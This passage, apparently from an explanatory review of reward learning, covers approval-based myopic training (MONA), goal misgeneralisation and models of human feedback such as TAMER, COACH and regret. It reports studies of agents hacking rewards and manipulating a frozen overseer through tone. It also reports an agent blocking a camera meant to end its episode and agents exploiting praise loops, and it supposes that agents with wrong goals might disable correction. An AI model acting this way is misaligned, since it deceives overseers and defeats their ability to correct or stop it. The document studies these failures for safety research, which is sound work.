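| MONA with approval from the intended policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath replaced the ideal approval with the output of two classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The agent never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The agent may not have learned enough to do either, so the result is weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe.

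Approval based on results wasn't safe in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten application by the decision a frozen copy of the model made on it. The agent learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. They conclude that the overseer should score an action by the effects it can foresee, not by the action's actual effects. This rule has a drawback after the environment changes, because the overseer often needs to see the results to notice that its expectations are out of date.

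A compromise is to let the agent optimise the true rewards over a few steps and rely on approval after that. Looking further ahead can help an agent recover from outdated approval, but it can also let the agent discover a hack. On the five-place map, an agent with outdated values had to look three steps ahead to find its way round the wall. In Camera Dropbox, agents with less accurate approval had to look further ahead to do the task well, but this also made them more likely to block the camera.

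### Goals that fail to transfer

Experiments from the early 2020s found that an agent trained on the right reward might not pursue the right goal, contrary to what people who favour goal feedback generally expect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

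They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. As with learning from several experts, the training levels have to vary in ways that distinguish the true goal from the alternatives. Thousands of different obstacle courses didn't do this because the coin was always at the end.

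In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in several kinds of system. One agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and −1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and missed apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost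 exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training agents on the environments where they fall furthest short of the best possible return helps. This shortfall, called regret, is high when an agent runs past the coin in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so the method would give it more of those levels. An earlier study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned to seek the coin after it continued learning in the changed levels without any reward information. Both methods still require the agent to experience some levels where the coin is not at the end.

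The reward itself can also be wrong in a new environment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with a method called inverse reward design. They treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, but as good evidence only for the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt, and adjusts the reward until the robot takes good routes. If a new map has lava, the reward value for lava is untested, and a robot that takes it literally might walk into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design instead considers all the rewards that would explain the designer's choice, and can then avoid places where some of them are very low.

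### Comparing the two kinds of failure

An agent with an outdated strategy usually just fails at its task, like the one that pushes at the wall forever, but an agent with the wrong goal can do worse. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. Random behaviour would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

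But these results support approval less than they seem to. Collecting shields, collecting keys and following an expert were all good strategies in training, and an overseer would have approved of them. An agent trained on that approval could have made the same mistakes. Christiano accepts that agents selected because they earn approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere. The experiments show that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the right goal, but they don't show that approval works better, because none of them trained a comparison agent on approval.

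The harm an outdated strategy does also depends on what its actions now cause. Pushing against a wall wastes time, but opening a valve that used to fill a tank could flood a building if someone has moved the pipe.

In most of these tests, the researchers had also stopped training the agent. The reward was still correct, so further training could have corrected the behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested this with an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it removed nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In another version, trees could not grow back once they were all gone, so the agent's mistake was permanent even though its reward was still correct.

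### The dispute over short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. One concern is that an agent trained only on immediate approval may still learn to pursue long-term aims. If the overseer approves of actions because of their distant effects, the agent has to predict those effects to know which action will earn approval.

Critics also argue that approval is equivalent to a reward. For any table of approval scores M(s,a), they define the reward

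R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. An agent that maximises R over the long run prefers the same actions as a short-sighted agent that maximises M. If the incentives are the same, they see no safety benefit in approval.

Suppose the approval scores in the five-place map are the old action values. Before the wall goes up, R is −1 for every move, which matches the true reward. After it goes up, a push at A has an approval score of −1 and leaves the agent at A, where the best score is also −1. R therefore gives the push 0, and the agent pushes forever without penalty. Turning approval into a reward recovers the true reward for moves made before the change, but it scores the push's new outcome with values from the old strategy.

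The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence its own scores. If it can, an agent that maximises long-run reward has a reason to reach situations where it can inflate them, but a short-sighted agent doesn't. MONA relies on this difference.

The main disagreement is about how much the overseer must be able to predict. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion, could train it by rewarding wins. To approve its moves one at a time, they would have needed to understand each move's merits. Top players at first thought AlphaGo's "Move 37" was a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Critics argue that an overseer who can judge such actions is already predicting their outcomes, and would do better to wait and see what happens.

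Defenders answer that if outcomes take decades to arrive, someone has to predict them anyway. They add that the overseer could be a team with AI assistants, or a person judging a debate between two AI systems, and could be slower than the agent but more able. They also expect small errors in approval to do less harm than small errors in a reward. In one case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each turn would have disapproved. Critics reply that the same person could have given those turns a low reward, so the improvement comes from human attention, not from approval itself.

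Manipulation is harder to rule out. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain persuasive propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines it in enough detail to tell whether the plan is good, the propaganda might persuade them. The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker supports this concern, because the agent manipulated an overseer that played out the rest of the task.

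The programming experiment suggests that overseers don't always have to predict so much. The scorer checked only whether the tests were valid and correct, and the MONA agent still learned to write good code. General standards of good work were enough there, but programmers already know those standards. For an unfamiliar task, the overseer might have to judge actions by their likely results.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it fits a plan that the overseer could complete alone. Their preferred overseer approves any action it can see is useful, even if it doesn't know how to do the rest of the task. This lets the agent do more, since judging a plan is often easier than making one. An overseer could also rely on a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, but then it has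 to trust that predictor. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

None of the experiments shows that approval can guide an agent that is more capable than its overseer. In both language-model tasks, the model that scored the first step was the same as the one being trained. The theorem about copying guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the policy behind the approval. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the evidence for scoring a model's steps comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence doesn't show that the scores would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

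### Whether the overseer can respond to a change

Approval can work very well after the environment changes if the overseer understands the change. Someone who knows about the wall can score the move from S to B at 0 and the move to A at −2, and an agent that acts on these scores takes the right route without trial and error. An overseer who doesn't know about the wall will approve of walking to A and pushing. Under MONA, the overseer can't change the score of that first push after seeing it fail, but can see that the agent hasn't moved and disapprove of the next push.

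An agent with the correct reward doesn't need an overseer who knows the route, because it can find the route through practice. But the reward must also be correct for the new outcome. If the designer never tested a failed move and the reward gives it 0 instead of −1, the agent will push forever. The table compares the three cases.

| What guides the agent | The overseer can give fresh feedback | The overseer can't |
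|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | goes through B once the overseer knows about the wall | pushes for ever |
| Correct reward, with time to practise | goes through B | goes through B |
| Reward that gives 0 for a failed push | goes through B once the overseer corrects the reward and the agent retrains | pushes for ever |

When no overseer is available, an approval-directed agent has to rely on its predictions of what the overseer would say. Christiano recommends that, when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes require the agent to consult him even if it is confident of the answer. If the overseer is unavailable, the agent could wait, which would cause a delay but avoid a possible mistake. A rule to ask only in unfamiliar situations would be less reliable, because the agent may be unable to see that anything has changed.

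The agent's training can also affect whether the overseer can respond. In Camera Dropbox, the camera was meant to end the episode after the first box, and the ordinary agent learned to block it. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal may have a similar reason to disable anything that would let people correct that goal. An agent trained only on immediate approval gets no later reward from blocking the camera, so it will block it only if the overseer approves of that step or it learned the habit elsewhere.

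## Do people's judgements express goals or strategies?

Human feedback, including an overseer's approval, helps after the environment changes only if it contains the right information. A trainer who presses a button marked "good" may mean that the outcome was good or that the agent's action was sensible. In the first case, a learner can treat the presses as a reward and use them to plan in a new environment, but in the second, doing so would mean planning with a strategy from the old one. Researchers have proposed several models of what people mean and tested some of them on real trainers.

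### Feedback as a judgement of an action's quality

When an ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward, it has to work out which of its past actions led to it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer does this work for the agent by considering an action's long-term effects before responding to it. In their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the agent learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback, because the trainer has already taken the future into account.

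For this to work, Ĥ only has to rank the actions as the trainer would, but replanning after a change also requires its scores to be the right size. On the five-place map, praise for moving from S to A would partly reflect the trainer's belief that A leads to G, so the praise becomes outdated when the wall goes up unless the trainer is still there to correct it.

Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less praise later. They hadn't tested this, but they recommended learning methods that could adapt as trainers' feedback changed.

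### Feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

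The researchers programmed the dog in advance to behave in one of the three ways for two rounds and then always take the detour in the third. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third round, a step that was the same in every case.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

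Trainers tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. This pattern is strong evidence against treating feedback as a fixed score for each action. It also fits the example of the coach on the five-place map, who was right to send a wavering novice through B but should have stopped once the novice improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles A^π, the advantage over the learner's current policy. This would explain why trainers give less praise as a learner masters a task, since an action that the learner always takes has an advantage of 0 over its own policy. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback *f* to change the policy's parameters θ directly:

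Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. If the feedback equals A^π, the policy converges to a local optimum. When the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change. A TAMER agent, by contrast, treats fading praise as a sign that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case where this made a robot unlearn what it had learned.

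The trainers' feedback doesn't match A^π exactly, though. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than its policy, so its feedback should be about 0. But trainers punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse. They may have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the best route, or expected it to improve. Some trainers also punished the detour when the dog had behaved worse before.

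Trainers may even allow for mistakes that the learner hasn't made yet. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked ten graduate students to judge an agent that could take either of two equally good routes, one of which ran beside some pits. Six preferred the safer route, mostly because the agent was less likely to fall in, and four had no preference. The sample is tiny, but the reason makes sense while the agent is still exploring at random. It no longer applies once the agent walks reliably.

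In simulations of the same task, the agent learned faster when its trainer praised only one route, even the risky one, than when the trainer praised both. This kind of teaching may transfer poorly. If a wall later blocks the praised route, the agent has no feedback to show that the other was just as good.

### Rewards as messages

Trainers might still intend their rewards as incentives but be bad at choosing them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared this explanation with another, in which a reward is a message that the learner did the right thing. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a learner can earn more rewards by going in a loop. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that understands the message goes home, while one that wants biscuits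 goes back and forth to collect more, like the agent in Klassen's row of places. An owner who meant the biscuits as incentives would notice this and change the rewards.

In the first experiment, 39 trainers judged single steps by 24 different dogs in a garden of nine squares. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to the house and stay off the flower beds. 36 of the trainers gave feedback that would reward a dog for going round in a loop. The result didn't depend on how the researchers converted scolding and biscuits into numbers, because they had also asked each trainer which sequences of punishments and treats a dog would enjoy overall. Feedback labelled as rewards, such as biscuits and belly rubs, produced loops about as often as feedback labelled as praise.

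Most trainers used one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even if it led away from the house, and punished steps into the flower beds. The remaining eight fell into several smaller groups.

These strategies would transfer differently. If the owner puts a fence across the path, "go up from here" may become bad advice, while "keep off the flowers" would still be correct. But feedback about squares can leave out part of the goal. Most of the 16 trainers who gave this kind of feedback had mentioned the house when the researchers asked what the dog should learn, yet a dog that maximised their rewards could stay on the path forever.

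Trainers reduced their rewards as a dog improved, but only slowly. In one experiment, after the dog had performed the task perfectly for seven days in a row, trainers still rewarded the intermediate steps, though the total for one six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero. The decline partly supports the idea that feedback is an advantage over the current policy, but an exact advantage would have fallen to zero for steps that the dog always took correctly.

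In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned. Some treated feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted, while others tried to collect as much reward as possible. In the main version, 180 people trained one dog each for ten game days. They taught the task to the dogs that treated feedback as evidence, but generally failed to teach all of it to the dogs that maximised reward. Those dogs learned to stay on the path and then went back and forth along it. Their trainers could have stopped this by giving less reward for intermediate steps, but they didn't reduce it any more than other trainers did. Simulated trainers who gave a large reward only at the house, and punished mistakes, taught every type of dog, so the reward-maximising dogs were able to learn the task.

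This is good evidence that people's first instinct is to give strategy feedback, even when it isn't working. The experiments were short, so trainers might still learn to give better incentives with more practice. The habit isn't limited to people giving feedback. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

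### Choosing between two clips

When people choose between two clips of behaviour, the usual assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward is called the partial-return model. The probability that a person prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σ₁r − Σ₂r)

where Σ₁r and Σ₂r are the total rewards in the two clips. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns a difference into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

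Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. In their regret model, each clip gets a score for how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The regret of a clip is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. On the five-place map before the wall goes up, a clip of the agent going S→A→G and a clip of it going S→B→S both last two steps and earn −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 2 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first.

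The models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car escaping from a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car hasn't lost anything yet, so its clip has the higher partial return, although most people would surely prefer the escape. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the prize raises the partial return, but buying the ticket still counts as a mistake under regret.

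To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a 10×10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. After removing people who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model on how badly it predicted those preferences, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, the partial return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57.

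Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither model predicted them well. Partial return typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choice a person made, while regret assigned about 57%. A separate test supports the main idea behind regret more strongly. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

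If people's judgements express strategies, a learner can still recover a goal from them by finding a reward under which the clips people chose have low regret. It then plans with that reward. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 new maps with different layouts but the same true reward. The regret model and the partial-return model did about equally well with some amounts of training data, and the regret model did better with the others. In the two cases with the largest gap, the partial-return model failed to produce near-optimal behaviour about twice as often as the regret model.

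The learner needs to know which kind of judgement people are making. In simulations, each model worked best on preferences that fitted it. Wrongly assuming partial return did less harm than wrongly assuming regret, which may be one reason the partial return model, the usual choice, has worked reasonably well in practice. But a learner that wrongly assumes partial return learns advantages and treats them as rewards, as Knox and colleagues showed in their later paper.

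The same confusion could affect language models. Developers usually train them on preferences between single replies and then choose each reply without adding up scores for later ones. Knox argues in the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* that this approach makes more sense if the learned scores are advantages, because an advantage already includes the later consequences.

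### When the trainer is wrong about the environment

To compute regret, a person needs some idea of what each action leads to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial to test whether changing this idea changes the feedback when the goal stays the same. The 211 participants, mostly university students, helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. The short route ran along the edges of the holes, and the safer one went around them.

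Participants first saw pictures of the ground, which showed either dry grass or ice. They then rated how likely Elfie was to slip, and drew some routes of their own. Next, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe. They told the others that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants rated the risk again, then gave feedback in three different games:

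- they chose the better of two routes;
- they corrected a route by dragging points on it;
- they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her replan.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn whether the ground was really slippery. The researchers scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

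The instructions had a large effect. People who read that the ground was stable gave feedback that favoured the short routes much more, by about one standard deviation. The researchers then estimated how much of this effect came through people's beliefs about slipping:

| Picture | Effect through beliefs (95% interval) | Remaining effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
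| Ice | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean the feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground. Beliefs explain about half of the effect with the grass picture and a third with the ice picture.

The total effect is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The split is less certain because they didn't assign beliefs at random, and a single rating may not capture everything that participants believed. Some participants may also have chosen whichever route they thought the instructions called for, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route.

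Shaheen and colleagues found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback. This suggests that replacing comparisons with corrections won't solve the problem, though it doesn't prove that all three are equally affected. The instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings. The researchers didn't train an agent on the feedback, but they cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang (2020) in which a learner that ignored a person's mistaken beliefs could infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

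If a trainer wrongly believes that dry ground is slippery, a learner can mistake the resulting detour for a dislike of squares near holes. On a new map, Elfie would then avoid edges even if a safe edge were the only quick way to the cookie. Similarly, a learner that didn't know about the wall could conclude that the expert disliked A.

Letting the trainer watch Elfie walk might help, but a cautious trainer may never let her go near an edge, and so never find out that she can walk there safely. Beliefs about the learner can cause similar problems. Shaheen and colleagues describe a study by Dandekar and colleagues (2025), which found that people's preferences depend on what they think the agent can do. If the agent has improved without the trainer noticing, the trainer's feedback may still suit the agent as it was before.

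### Changing what people express

Researchers can also try to change how people judge, so that the feedback fits the model the learner uses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested several ways of doing this with the delivery van. In each experiment, they guided one group towards judging by partial return and another towards judging by regret, and gave a control group no guidance. All three groups knew the true reward.

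| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the correct score next to each clip | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught this with the van, then tested people on a spaceship task | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed only the question | 9 | yes, but small | not significant |

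Showing people the scores worked, although nobody had told them to use the scores. A designer can't do this in practice, because anyone who could calculate the scores would already have the reward. Teaching people to calculate the scores is more practical, but regret is tiring to calculate. In the spaceship task, people who had learned to do it said they found it harder to concentrate. Their choices also had less room to shift towards regret, because the control group's choices already fitted it quite well.

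In the question experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference, probably for the same reason as in the spaceship task.

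Most of the changes also helped the learner find a better reward. The exception was teaching people to judge by partial return in the original task. Their choices fitted the model better, but the learner did worse with them than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial-return preferences leave out. For example, if all the clips are the same length, the learner can't tell from the choices whether a constant has been added to every reward, and on the five-place map such a constant was enough to stop the agent from finishing.

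In the experiments with nine or ten people per group, the significance tests compared individual choices, and each person made about 50 of them. A few unusual people could therefore have strongly affected the results, so the small effects of wording in particular need a larger study.

A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A sensible trip through a tunnel could end badly, which separated the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would add the reward in the clip to the prospects at the end of it. People's judgements moved only slightly in that direction, but significantly towards regret. The wording of a question can clearly matter, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict how.

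### What each question would pass on after a change

The five-place map shows why the question matters for transfer. Suppose the wall between A and G has gone up, and a person compares two clips. In one, the agent goes S→B→C. In the other, it goes to A and pushes at the wall. The person may know about the wall, or may still rely on the old map and think the push failed by a freak accident.

| What the person judges | Score for S→B→C | Score for the push | Chance of preferring S→B→C |
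|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Decisions, knowing about the wall | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Decisions, using the old map | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Reward plus prospects at the end, using the old map | −1 | −1 | 50% |

Judgements about decisions help most when the person understands the change and do the most harm when they don't. Judging only the reward within the clip avoids the mistake, but gives the agent no information about which way to go. The last row is a tie because the person sees that the agent is still at A but overestimates how good it is to be there.

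Longer clips can reduce the problem. If both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, the person doesn't have to guess what comes next. Going S→B→C→G earns −3, while going to A, pushing once, and then going back and round through B earns −6, whatever the person believes about the wall. Knox and colleagues show that the partial-return and regret models make the same predictions for such clips if nothing in the environment is random. But a long clip makes it harder for the learner to tell which steps led to the preference, and some tasks take too long for anyone to watch to the end.

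Researchers could also ask the same people about both outcomes and decisions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. People would say, for example, that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but that buying a ticket is a bad decision. If the odds later changed, the learner could keep the answers about outcomes and ask again about the decision. Asking trainers how they think the environment works, as Shaheen and colleagues did with their question about slipping, would also help keep the learner from mistaking a false belief for a preference.

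## What happens when a learner plans with human judgements

A TAMER agent takes whichever action it expects the trainer to praise most, and looks no further ahead. If the wall between A and G goes up after the trainer has left, the agent walks to A and pushes against the wall. But some of the praise may have been for reaching the goal. If the trainer always praised arriving at G, an agent that added up the praise it expected along a whole route might find the way through B.

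Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that what a trainer can teach an agent through feedback depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next piece of feedback, so the trainer can teach it a policy but not a goal, and has to manage every step. With γ near 1, the agent adds up feedback over many steps, and the trainer can express a policy, a goal or a mixture. For example, a score of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step would specify the goal completely. An agent that planned with such feedback could find better routes than the trainer knew and cope when the usual route was blocked.

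Earlier researchers had mostly avoided far-sighted agents. With programmed rewards, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9, but projects that used human feedback typically set it between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER set it to 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second in the future counted for 13% of its value.

### Positive circuits

The reason seems to be that trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, yet their trainers mostly praised them.

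With so much praise, some loop of behaviour is likely to earn a positive total. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. It matters most in an episodic task, which ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that doesn't discount future reward then earns the most by never finishing, however much the trainer praises success, because finishing stops the praise. The reward-maximising dogs that went back and forth along the garden path had found such a loop.

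Suppose a trainer on the five-place map gives +1 for moving from S to A, +1 for moving from A to G, and −0.5 for stepping back from A to S. Finishing from A is worth 1. Going back and forth between A and S forever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.82. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth almost 25, so the trainer would have to give about 25 times as much praise for reaching G to make finishing the better choice.

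Knox and Stone tested the effect using feedback from 19 people who had trained the car. They modelled each person's feedback and had new agents learn from the models at different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible result at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents also collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at the wrong objective. However, these people had trained short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones.

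A second experiment removed this problem by having 42 people train agents that already used the discount factor (γ) being tested. The task was to lead a robot through a small grid to some water. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a positive circuit. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had still created one.

Trainers did adapt to some extent. Most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that the robot responded only to punishment. Pure punishment removes positive circuits, because the agent then does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. But any ending stops the punishment, so if falling into a pit ends the episode and the pit is closer than the water, the agent will head for the pit.

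### Making the task continuing

Another solution is to make the task continuing, so that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start and later feedback still counts. On the map, going from S through A to G then earns 1 per step, while going back and forth between S and A earns 0.25, so the agent now prefers to reach G. Adding a constant *c* to all feedback adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every state, which doesn't change any decision. Uniformly generous feedback therefore does no harm, but the agent can still prefer a loop if it earns more praise per step than the route to the goal.

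Knox and Stone tested this in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) with an algorithm called VI-TAMER. Like TAMER, it learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, but it treats the predictions as rewards and plans with them. It plans by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. VI-TAMER has an accurate model of how actions change the state and makes about 40 passes over the whole grid during each step, so its behaviour is close to optimal for the feedback so far.

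The grid had 30 states, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Online workers watched the robot and pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, pressing faster for stronger feedback. The researchers told them to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, but did not tell them how to use the keys. After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 20 to 23 people remained at each of five discount factors.

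The agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest success rate. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time a far-sighted agent had learned successfully from live human feedback. But short-sighted agents had learned the same task about as well, so the benefit of planning could appear only after the environment changed.

### The blocked-path test

The researchers then placed an obstacle two squares below the goal, on the shortest route. They tested only agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps during training, and gave each one 100 steps to reach it again, with no new feedback from the trainers.

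| Discount factor | Successfully trained agents | Reached the goal despite the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0 |
| 0.7 | not stated | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Agents did clearly better at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). But with 19 agents, the true success rate at γ = 0.99 could plausibly be from about 27% to 68%. The poor result at γ = 1 is less surprising, because in a continuing task without discounting, every circuit with a positive total has infinite value, so the agent has no sound way to choose between them.

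The researchers also helped the agents by resetting the predicted feedback to 0 for the two moves that had previously led into the blocked square, because the agents couldn't know how the trainer would judge those moves now. This removed any old praise for walking into the obstacle. Outside an experiment, somebody would first have to notice which feedback was out of date.

The effect of a score of 0 also depends on the scores of the other steps. If most of them earn praise, the agent avoids a move worth 0, but if most earn punishment, 0 is better than average and the agent may keep pushing, as an agent with the true reward would on the five-place map. The choice of 0 could therefore have helped some agents in the experiment and harmed others.

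Knox and Stone conclude that agents trained with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself. The test doesn't quite show this, because an agent that plans can get round an obstacle even when the feedback expresses only a policy. They point out that a trainer who gives +1 for every step on the desired route and −1 for every other step communicates nothing about the goal, and some participants described training in roughly this way.

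Suppose a trainer gives this kind of feedback on the continuing version of the five-place map before the wall goes up, scoring the best move from each place +1 and the other −1. Afterwards, somebody resets the score for the push to 0. Each trip through B now earns −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, while pushing earns nothing. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes the route through B. At γ = 0.7, it goes to A for the immediate +1 and then pushes forever. Its choice changes at about γ = 0.81. This resembles the pattern in the experiment, although the agent knows only which moves the trainer used to recommend.

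The calculation assumes that the trainer has judged the moves at B and C. In the grid experiment, many agents may never have visited the squares they needed for a detour. Their successes are therefore good evidence that planning makes old human feedback more useful after a change, but weak evidence that the feedback contained a goal.

In a separate test, the agents started from ten squares off the shortest route, with no obstacle. Agents trained at higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached it from all ten squares. Some of these squares may have been new to the agents, so copying the usual route wouldn't have been enough. But the discount factor also affected where agents went during training. Those at γ = 0.99 may have explored more of these squares and received feedback there, and Knox and Stone acknowledge this could explain part of the difference.

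### Planning in larger tasks

VI-TAMER can update every state because the task has only 30. In a large task, an agent usually has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tried this with a version called aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible paths of 40 steps from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them.

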